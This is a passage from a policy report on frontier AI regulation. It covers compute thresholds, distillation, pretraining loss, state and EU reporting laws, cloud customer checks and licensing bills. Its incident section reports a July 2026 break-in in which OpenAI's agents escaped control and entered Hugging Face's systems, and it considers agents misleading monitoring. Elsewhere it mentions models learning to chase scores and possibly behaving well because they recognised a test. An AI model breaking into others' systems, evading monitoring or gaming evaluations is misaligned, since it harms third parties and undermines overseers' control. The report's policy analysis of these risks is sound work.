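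### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

A single compute total counts every operation as equally valuable. Epoch AI, in an analysis written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, uses OpenAI's o1 to show how misleading this can be. OpenAI probably made o1 by training GPT-4o further with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. But the reinforcement learning, combined with longer reasoning at inference, raised the score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%.

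Shortly before o1's release, Heim and Koessler wrote that they expected post-training enhancements would not let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Their advice to leave post-training out of the count is now out of date. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining was growing four- or fivefold a year. Thresholds now need to count post-training compute, but this does not fix the 10^26 threshold, because Anthropic's totals already include reinforcement learning.

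In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". This causes a different problem because laws usually count only the compute used to train the student, which learns more per operation than it would from ordinary text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model distils it into a student with 30 billion parameters, using 5 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Running the teacher on those tokens adds 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total is still below the threshold. The total exceeds it, at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, only if it includes the teacher's own training. The student's legal status therefore depends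 on whether the rules count that training. Counting all of it would be odd, though, because every small model distilled from a large one would then count as large, however weak it was.

The total can also leave out the work of training separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and of using existing models to filter data or build practice tasks. Epoch AI estimates that generating artificial data for Microsoft's phi-4 used the equivalent of about 25% of the model's pretraining budget. The EU counts the generation of artificial data, but the revoked American order did not.

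A threshold on training compute does not count compute spent after training. *More compute, more capability* reports experiments in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models different token limits on the same tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that the best current models could reliably complete from about two hours of a skilled person's time to about 14. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, 50 million tokens take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the model's training compute, so even a perfectly accurate count of training compute would miss this difference in what the model could do.

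### Testing what a model can do

An alternative is to regulate models by their capabilities. For example, a law could apply to any model that can find and exploit weaknesses in a well-defended network, however much compute it took to train. Testing for the capability itself would cover models that reached it with less compute through distillation or more efficient algorithms.

AISI's results show how hard such a rule would be to write. If the law covered models that can complete an eight-hour hacking task, the best current models would fall outside it when tested with 2.5 million tokens and inside it when tested with 50 million. The law would need to set a token limit for the test, but AISI finds that later models gain more from extra tokens, so a limit that is generous today may become too small. Finding where performance levels off can also be expensive. One recent model used up to a billion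 tokens on a single test that involved rebuilding existing software from scratch.

A capability threshold also cannot require a developer to secure its computers before training, because a regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler exclude capability tests as a first filter for this reason. They add that a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker. Kaplan considers a broad index harder to manipulate, because a company that wanted a low score across many tests would have to ship a worse product or lie. Both views favour a wide range of tests over a pass mark on a single test.

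### Measuring pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for comparing models by pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity in another form. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data as well as extra compute, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also keeps falling as models improve, whereas ordinary tests stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly.

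Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal, in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model stood at 0.732 in November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take two and a half months, although a trend fitted to less than a year of models is weak evidence.

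Kaplan welcomes the publication of these figures but raises three objections to loss as a limit. The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, along with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
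| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The problem is not limited to these two models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products improved enormously.

Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how training winds down in its last stage, or add a second training goal alongside prediction. Neither change has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. Even honest companies would have no reason to choose the method with the lower loss.

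The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers intended. Kaplan supports this argument by comparing four recent Claude models on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, with the other two in between.

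The evidence for the third objection is weak because it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and concedes that lower loss also brings a risk, since models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. The first two objections do not depend on these results and are enough to rule out loss as the only trigger for legal duties.

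Companies also measure loss on different scales. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. The gap between Fable 5.2's published loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 therefore does not show which model predicts better. A common limit would need a shared test text that no developer had trained on, and a measure of loss per character or per word. Without these, loss is most useful for following one company's progress over time.

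Kaplan would keep it as an early warning and also track capabilities after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that AI's share in developing new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

### Measuring the company

A threshold based on the developer's size avoids much of the accounting trouble. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of $1 billion a year in AI research spending, it doesn't matter whether a company uses its compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning or a teacher model, because all of it appears in the same budget. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending. S.B. 53 uses it as a second test, and reserves its fuller duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million a year. But a new laboratory with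 rich investors can train a very large model before it has any revenue.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest adding up all the compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities and limiting the total. This measure falls between money and single training runs. Their purpose is to slow development, but a regulator could use the same total to decide which companies the rules cover. It would be difficult to separate capability research from safety research, since companies would have reason to relabel one as the other to stay under the limit. Westover and Sheffield prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work, and they note that the simplest version would count everything an AI company does.

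The table of falling costs shows a weakness in all size tests. A company that spends $5 million on a training run is far below any of these limits, but in two years that amount could train a model that matches one costing $174 million today.

Combining tests reduces these errors if, as Heim and Koessler propose, crude measures trigger light duties and better measures trigger demanding ones. In the example, every developer planning a run above 10^25 FLOP would send the regulator a short notification, including the developer of the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model. A developer whose revenue or spending made it a large company would also have to test all its significant models, including the distilled student that no compute threshold would catch. Dangerous results would then require specific safeguards, whatever the developer's size.

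A startup with one $17 million run would face little more than the notification, which answers most of Sacks's objection. But a small developer could train a dangerous model with, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP without having to notify anyone, so the regulator would probably learn of the model only after its release.

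## Requiring reports from developers and cloud providers

The lightest duty a law can place on the developers it covers is to report what they are doing. The facts worth reporting become available at different times. A developer knows months ahead that it will start a large training run, and its cloud provider knows at about the same time who has booked the chips. Test results exist only once there is a model to test. Incidents come without warning, so the deadline for reporting one can only start when the developer discovers it.

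Legislators also have to choose who receives a report. If a developer must publish it, researchers and customers can hold the company to its promises, but the company will leave out whatever might help a competitor or an attacker. A confidential report can contain more, though only a few officials will read it. The current laws require developers to publish safety plans and test summaries, and to report incidents and risks inside the company confidentially.

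### What the states and the EU require

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording, including the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the extra duties for "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

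California requires a company to comply with its own framework but does not prescribe how safe a model has to be, so a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. New York's wording is slightly stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

When a developer releases a new model, it must publish basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This is the only regular report that can cover a model before its release. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require their agencies to agree to any change.

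The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended form, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office, funded by large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services. Before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners and the people officials can contact. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act does not let the office reject a company on safety grounds. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it can respond to new problems without waiting for the legislature.

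According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a similar filing but delays the yearly audits and the duty to publish a framework until 2028.

None of the states requires a developer to announce a training run in advance. The EU comes closer by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that they will.

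| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, for new models |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office for frontier AI | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
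| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York in a May 2026 amendment | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Illinois penalties come from the General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

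The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. The states' main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A startup that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must report a critical incident in California, but the law sets no fine for failing to.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three state laws as apparently coordinated and says that together they bring American regulation closer to the EU's AI Act. This is fair for the disclosure requirements, but enforcement differs because a state attorney general has to sue to collect the main penalties, whereas the European Commission can impose a fine itself.

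### The break-in at Hugging Face under each law

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents looks like the kind of event that incident reporting is for, but it is doubtful that any of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report it.

Only California's law was in force that month, and McCandlish has argued that its threshold left the break-in outside the rules. But suppose the agents ran on a model above the threshold. The three states share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

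- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

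There is no public sign that the break-in injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, so the first three probably do not apply. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but these laws cover a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

The remaining possible trigger is deception, which the laws exclude if it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". On a plain reading, this exclusion doesn't cover a test of hacking skill, which is not designed to make a model deceive its developer. Agents that misled OpenAI's monitoring during such a test could therefore still trigger the duty to report. If they escaped without hiding anything from OpenAI, the company would not have to report the incident, even though the damage to Hugging Face would be the same.

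If the agents' behaviour did meet the definition, the reporting deadline would have depended on the state. Suppose OpenAI discovered the break-in at noon on Monday 20 July. New York and Illinois would have required a report by noon on Thursday. California would have allowed until 4 August, long enough for the same fault to affect another company before the state knew about it.

Some of California's other duties apply even if the break-in was not a critical safety incident. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using such agents internally, it would have to include the assessment in its next quarterly summary. If OpenAI promised in its published framework to contain agents in a particular way and failed to do so, the attorney general could seek a penalty. Hugging Face could also have reported the break-in, since the state must accept reports from the public. Officials do not have to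 review those reports.

The model is more likely to have been covered in the EU, where the threshold is lower. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. A break-in that exposed Europeans' personal data might qualify under the last of these. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, so the deadline in this example is 25 July.

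Since August the Commission has also been able to question a developer about an incident even if it doesn't meet the legal definition. The states could get some of the same benefit by adding to their list of incidents any case where a model enters another organisation's computers without authorisation, even if no one is hurt.

### Reports about clusters and customers

A developer and its cloud provider both know about a large training run, so a government can ask both and compare their answers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took this approach. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned runs, and the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report any very large computing clusters they had. Ansari gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

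An H100's rated speed is about 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 chips. But 32,000 chips can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months. A developer could therefore have been required to report a run even though the cluster it used was too small to be reported. The government would then have had no second source to check the developer's figure against.

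The order also directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreign training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for reporting foreign training runs, but the identity checks also rested on an order from 2021. Ansari takes Order 14110 as evidence that reporting by cloud providers is workable. This evidence is weak for customer checks because the rule was only a proposal.

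The proposed rule resembled the know-your-customer duties of banks, which must find out who is behind an account. Egan and Heim proposed a version for compute providers in 2023. In the general model, as Ansari describes it, the provider verifies who the customer is, who runs and ultimately owns it, and its stated purpose for the chips. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider also tracks the customer's total chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. The provider does not need to look at the customer's data or code.

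The invented company's run uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 rented chips. At the sustained speed used earlier, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the provider must warn the regulator when a customer reaches half that amount, it sends the warning after about two weeks, when less than a fifth of the run is finished. The regulator then has more than two months before the run ends to ask what the company is training.

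A provider cannot tell from chip-hours whether the company is training one large model, training twenty small ones or answering customers' questions. Heim and colleagues (2024), whose work Ansari summarises, note that providers already record the type of chip, how the chips are connected, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. Software trained on such records identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

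Even with that accuracy, many of the software's alarms will be false where AI training is rare. If one large job in twenty is AI training and the software misclassifies 5% of jobs of either kind, half of its alarms will be false. Ansari also notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work, and that it becomes less accurate when a customer spreads training across providers.

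Counting chip-hours also works less well when a developer spreads the work across several providers. If the invented company divided a run of 10^25 FLOP equally among three providers, each would see only a third of the threshold and none would send a warning. A regulator could add up the totals if every provider reported all its large customers and used the same identity number for each customer. The regulator would then hold a detailed record of who computes what, and Sastry and colleagues warn that spies could target this kind of record.

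Customer checks also don't cover companies that train on their own chips, such as Google, because no outside provider can confirm their reports.

### Disclosing how a company divides its compute

A regulator can also ask a developer how it divides all its compute, including chips it owns, among different uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The method is meant to verify a slowdown in which AI companies shift compute from developing more capable models to serving customers, but it could also support an ordinary reporting rule.

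First, the company keeps a log of every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, when the job ran and who was responsible for it. For research, the entry also points to the code and data. For inference, it identifies the model and includes a transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one. If an AI agent started the job, the log links the job to that agent, so an auditor can trace work that no employee ordered directly.

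The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs with a mixture of AI and human review. Any job that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
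| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the outputs later used in training | 2% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first and third rows add up to 66% for capabilities. In their example of a slowdown, that share falls to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers.

The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as having little effect on capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure.

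The sample is more reliable for detecting large-scale mislabelling than small amounts. If a tenth of the compute in this class went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would miss all of it only about 4% of the time. If the mislabelled share were 2%, the sample would miss it more than half the time. Both figures assume that the auditor can recognise capabilities work from a description, but Dean and Larsen admit that the category is hard to define.

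They also accept that the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even then. If this means 6% of total compute, the error is small enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20% but too large to rule out a hidden training run. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform nearly eight runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

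Anthropic has voluntarily begun to measure its own use of compute, how much AI research AI systems carry out themselves, and how well people oversee autonomous agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company published its methods in September so that other developers could use them. Anthropic wants to see whether AI is moving from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for example by choosing which research to pursue.

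Those two measurements concern dangers that a compute total cannot show, but they are harder for an outsider to check. An auditor can compare reported chip-hours with power bills and purchase records, but has no similar record for checking whether a researcher or an AI system made a decision. Anthropic itself calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

### False reports and trade secrets

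Developers write nearly all of these reports about themselves, and a report can be inaccurate even if the developer doesn't lie. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue that unclear rules for counting compute create loopholes. They propose seven principles to make the figures harder to manipulate and more consistent between companies, without discouraging companies from reducing risks. For example, a rule that counted the compute used in safety tests towards a threshold would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less.

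The state laws rely first on penalties to deter deliberate falsehoods. All three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A fine of $1 million will not deter a company with billions in revenue if telling the truth would cost it more than the fine. Dean and Larsen therefore suggest moving disclosures of compute into a company's financial reports, where false statements have more serious consequences. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be held liable for errors.

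Employees are another safeguard, since they may know that a developer's report is false. California forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on the risk of critical incidents and who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these disclosures. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Engineers whose jobs don't involve these risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

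Illinois also requires an audit. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these versions on its premises and take no copies. The audit covers whether the developer met its legal duties, including following its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough.

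Protections for trade secrets limit what outsiders can check. In all three states, developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Illinois guarantees its officials only a redacted copy of the audit report. The only outsider with a right to see everything is therefore an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays.

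Incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The states will instead publish yearly summaries without company names, starting with California in 2027. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company a detailed summary described. Officials may therefore publish very little, which would make it harder for other developers to learn from the incidents.

An honest and complete report can also reach an agency that has no power to act on it. If a developer told California's Office of Emergency Services in a quarterly summary that one of its internal models might be escaping oversight, the office could pass the incident reports it receives to other authorities, but S.B. 53 would not let it order the developer to stop using the model. The attorney general could sue only if the developer violated the law, and accurately reporting a danger does not violate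 it. Anthropic supported several of the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need a larger role.

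## Requiring a licence before training or release

Licensing, unlike reporting, makes a developer wait for officials' approval even if nobody has found anything wrong. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, in 2023. The US government later turned against regulating frontier AI. But in 2026 it began holding back individual models without any licensing law, and members of Congress proposed laws that would give the government the power to do so openly.

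### The choices in a licensing scheme

The law must first specify which step needs approval. A licence to train comes earliest and is the easiest to enforce through hardware, because a cloud provider can refuse to start a large run until the customer shows a licence. But there is no model to test yet, so the regulator can judge only the developer's plans, its security and its record with earlier models. Waiting for approval may also be expensive. At the rent assumed earlier, $2.50 per chip per hour, 10,000 chips cost $600,000 a day, so a 30-day delay would cost $18 million if the developer had no other use for them.

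A licence to release lets the regulator examine the finished model while the company uses its chips for other work. It does nothing about harm that starts inside the company before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. A licence for internal use would cover that period, but it is hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily tell when employees start using a new model.

Governments could also license the company instead of each model. But withdrawing the licence would shut down everything the company sells, so a regulator may hesitate to withdraw it over one dangerous model.

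Someone then has to test the model, and the obvious candidate in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *Check Before Launch*, by the Washington think tank Third Way, calls CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessments. If CAISI spent all of it testing the 24 models that Kumar and Manning expected to exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, it would have $625,000 for each.

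The alternative is private testers, which the American bills call independent verification organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this industry would have to start from scratch. A government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. The case for private testers gets stronger if the law covers many more developers, but testers paid by the companies they judge have a reason to be lenient.

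The licensing standard can concern the developer's conduct or the model's behaviour. A conduct standard might require the developer to protect the model's weights, monitor its internal agents and run certain tests. An inspector can check all of this, but a developer can comply fully and still produce a dangerous model.

A standard for behaviour is closer to what matters, but it is much harder to prove that a model meets it. Suppose the standard allows a model to give real help with a biological weapon at most once in 10,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that the model meets it, testers need to make about 30,000 independent attempts without getting such help. Even then, the result applies only to attempts like the ones they made.

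Test results are often inconclusive, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. Under a true licence, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough before releasing it. If the government only has the power to block a release, officials have to show that the model is too dangerous, so a model with inconclusive results can be released.

A deadline for licensing decisions protects developers from a regulator that never decides, but the law must also set what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would let models through unexamined whenever the regulator was short of staff, while automatic refusal would punish developers for the government's delays. One compromise is to let the regulator extend the deadline once, with written reasons.

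Appeals also have to be quick. Frontier developers replace their best models within months, so a developer could win a year-long court case after the model had lost most of its commercial value. A technical panel could decide faster if it had access to the confidential test results and a deadline of, say, 30 days. Courts would then review only whether the procedure was fair.

### Licensing without a licensing law

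Compliance with Executive Order 14409, the June order on early government access to frontier models, is voluntary. The order also created a classified government assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Within weeks, the government had held back models from two companies.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant for goods and technology that leave the country, against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The directive formally cut off only people who were not US citizens, but it forced the company to withdraw both models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions...* (2026).

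OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed later in June. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI had planned an open launch, but the government asked for a limited preview instead, which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". OpenAI told the government which partners had access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

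Lawfare describes this as a licensing system in practice. That fits both cases, since neither company offered its model widely again until the government agreed. The Center for American Progress goes too far in seeing it as formalising government approval of frontier models, because nothing obliges the administration to treat the next model the same way.

The system controls access to finished models, and the government tests them. The administration has not published its framework, so outsiders cannot tell what standard a model has to meet or how a developer might appeal. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain what the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called unpredictable oversight and opaque standards.

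On 29 September President Trump also signed a voluntary accord with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October with a 120-day timetable and told the laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

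On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so the companies will hire their auditors before agreeing on what the auditors should check against. The accord has no penalties, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release if an auditor finds a problem.

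### Three federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, which are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws.

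| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| If the model is dangerous | Regulator can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block release | Government can block release |
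| Limits on the pace of development | No | Yes, if CAISI sets them | No |
| Sponsors | Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican | Democrat |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that creates a licence in the strict sense, because it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. It would still change the developer's position, because a company could normally challenge the denial of a licence in court as an official decision, whereas today it receives a request that it can't easily refuse.

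The SAFE AI Act does not require approval as such, but government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally as well as before release. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a law, if OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could seek compensation without waiting for a regulator to act.

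The draft is also the first federal bill to address the speed of AI development directly. CAISI could limit companies' "rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs they use to develop frontier models. Compute is one of those inputs, so the agency could presumably limit how much a company used. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

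Its sponsors, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other duties after 18 months.

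The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version on 23 July. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) sets the same thresholds for a catastrophe as the three state laws.

The July version places more duties on larger companies. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, large developers must also report catastrophic risks from internal use, and very large ones need independent verification. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

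The July version would also override state laws on catastrophic AI risk. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called the earlier discussion draft the best federal framework yet, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state law. ARI objected that the July bill would override state laws immediately, although the private testing industry would take years to set up. It also complained that the bill let the developer decide whether to release a dangerous model.

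Trahan's revision addresses both objections by leaving stronger state laws in place and letting the government block dangerous models. But Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so the bill has lost its Republican co-leader.

Other federal proposals use parts of the same design. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has staff who could judge some of the most sensitive test results.

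In September, Senate negotiators worked on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House bill introduced soon after the Hugging Face break-in would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In October, the Republican chair of the House committee that handles such bills said he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). A kill switch places no burden on harmless developers because it requires no permission in advance, but officials can use it only once they know about the danger.

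### A waiting period and a ban

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may be used to help build the next one. His plan, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026, also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training.

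The wait applies to internal use and is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, its researchers would have to work without the new model for a third to a half of that time, though they could keep using the previous one. The rule would need a definition of "much stronger", and officials would need access to the company's systems to see which model its researchers were using. Amodei opposes a general pause.

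The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A company could not get permission by passing tests.

A ban removes the need to decide how much testing is enough, but a precise definition matters even more than it does for a licence, because no regulator can correct a bad one case by case. The magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would criminalise existing AI systems. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would forbid an activity rather than a level of ability. Regulators would still have to decide how much automated help a research team may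 use.

### Capture by the leading companies

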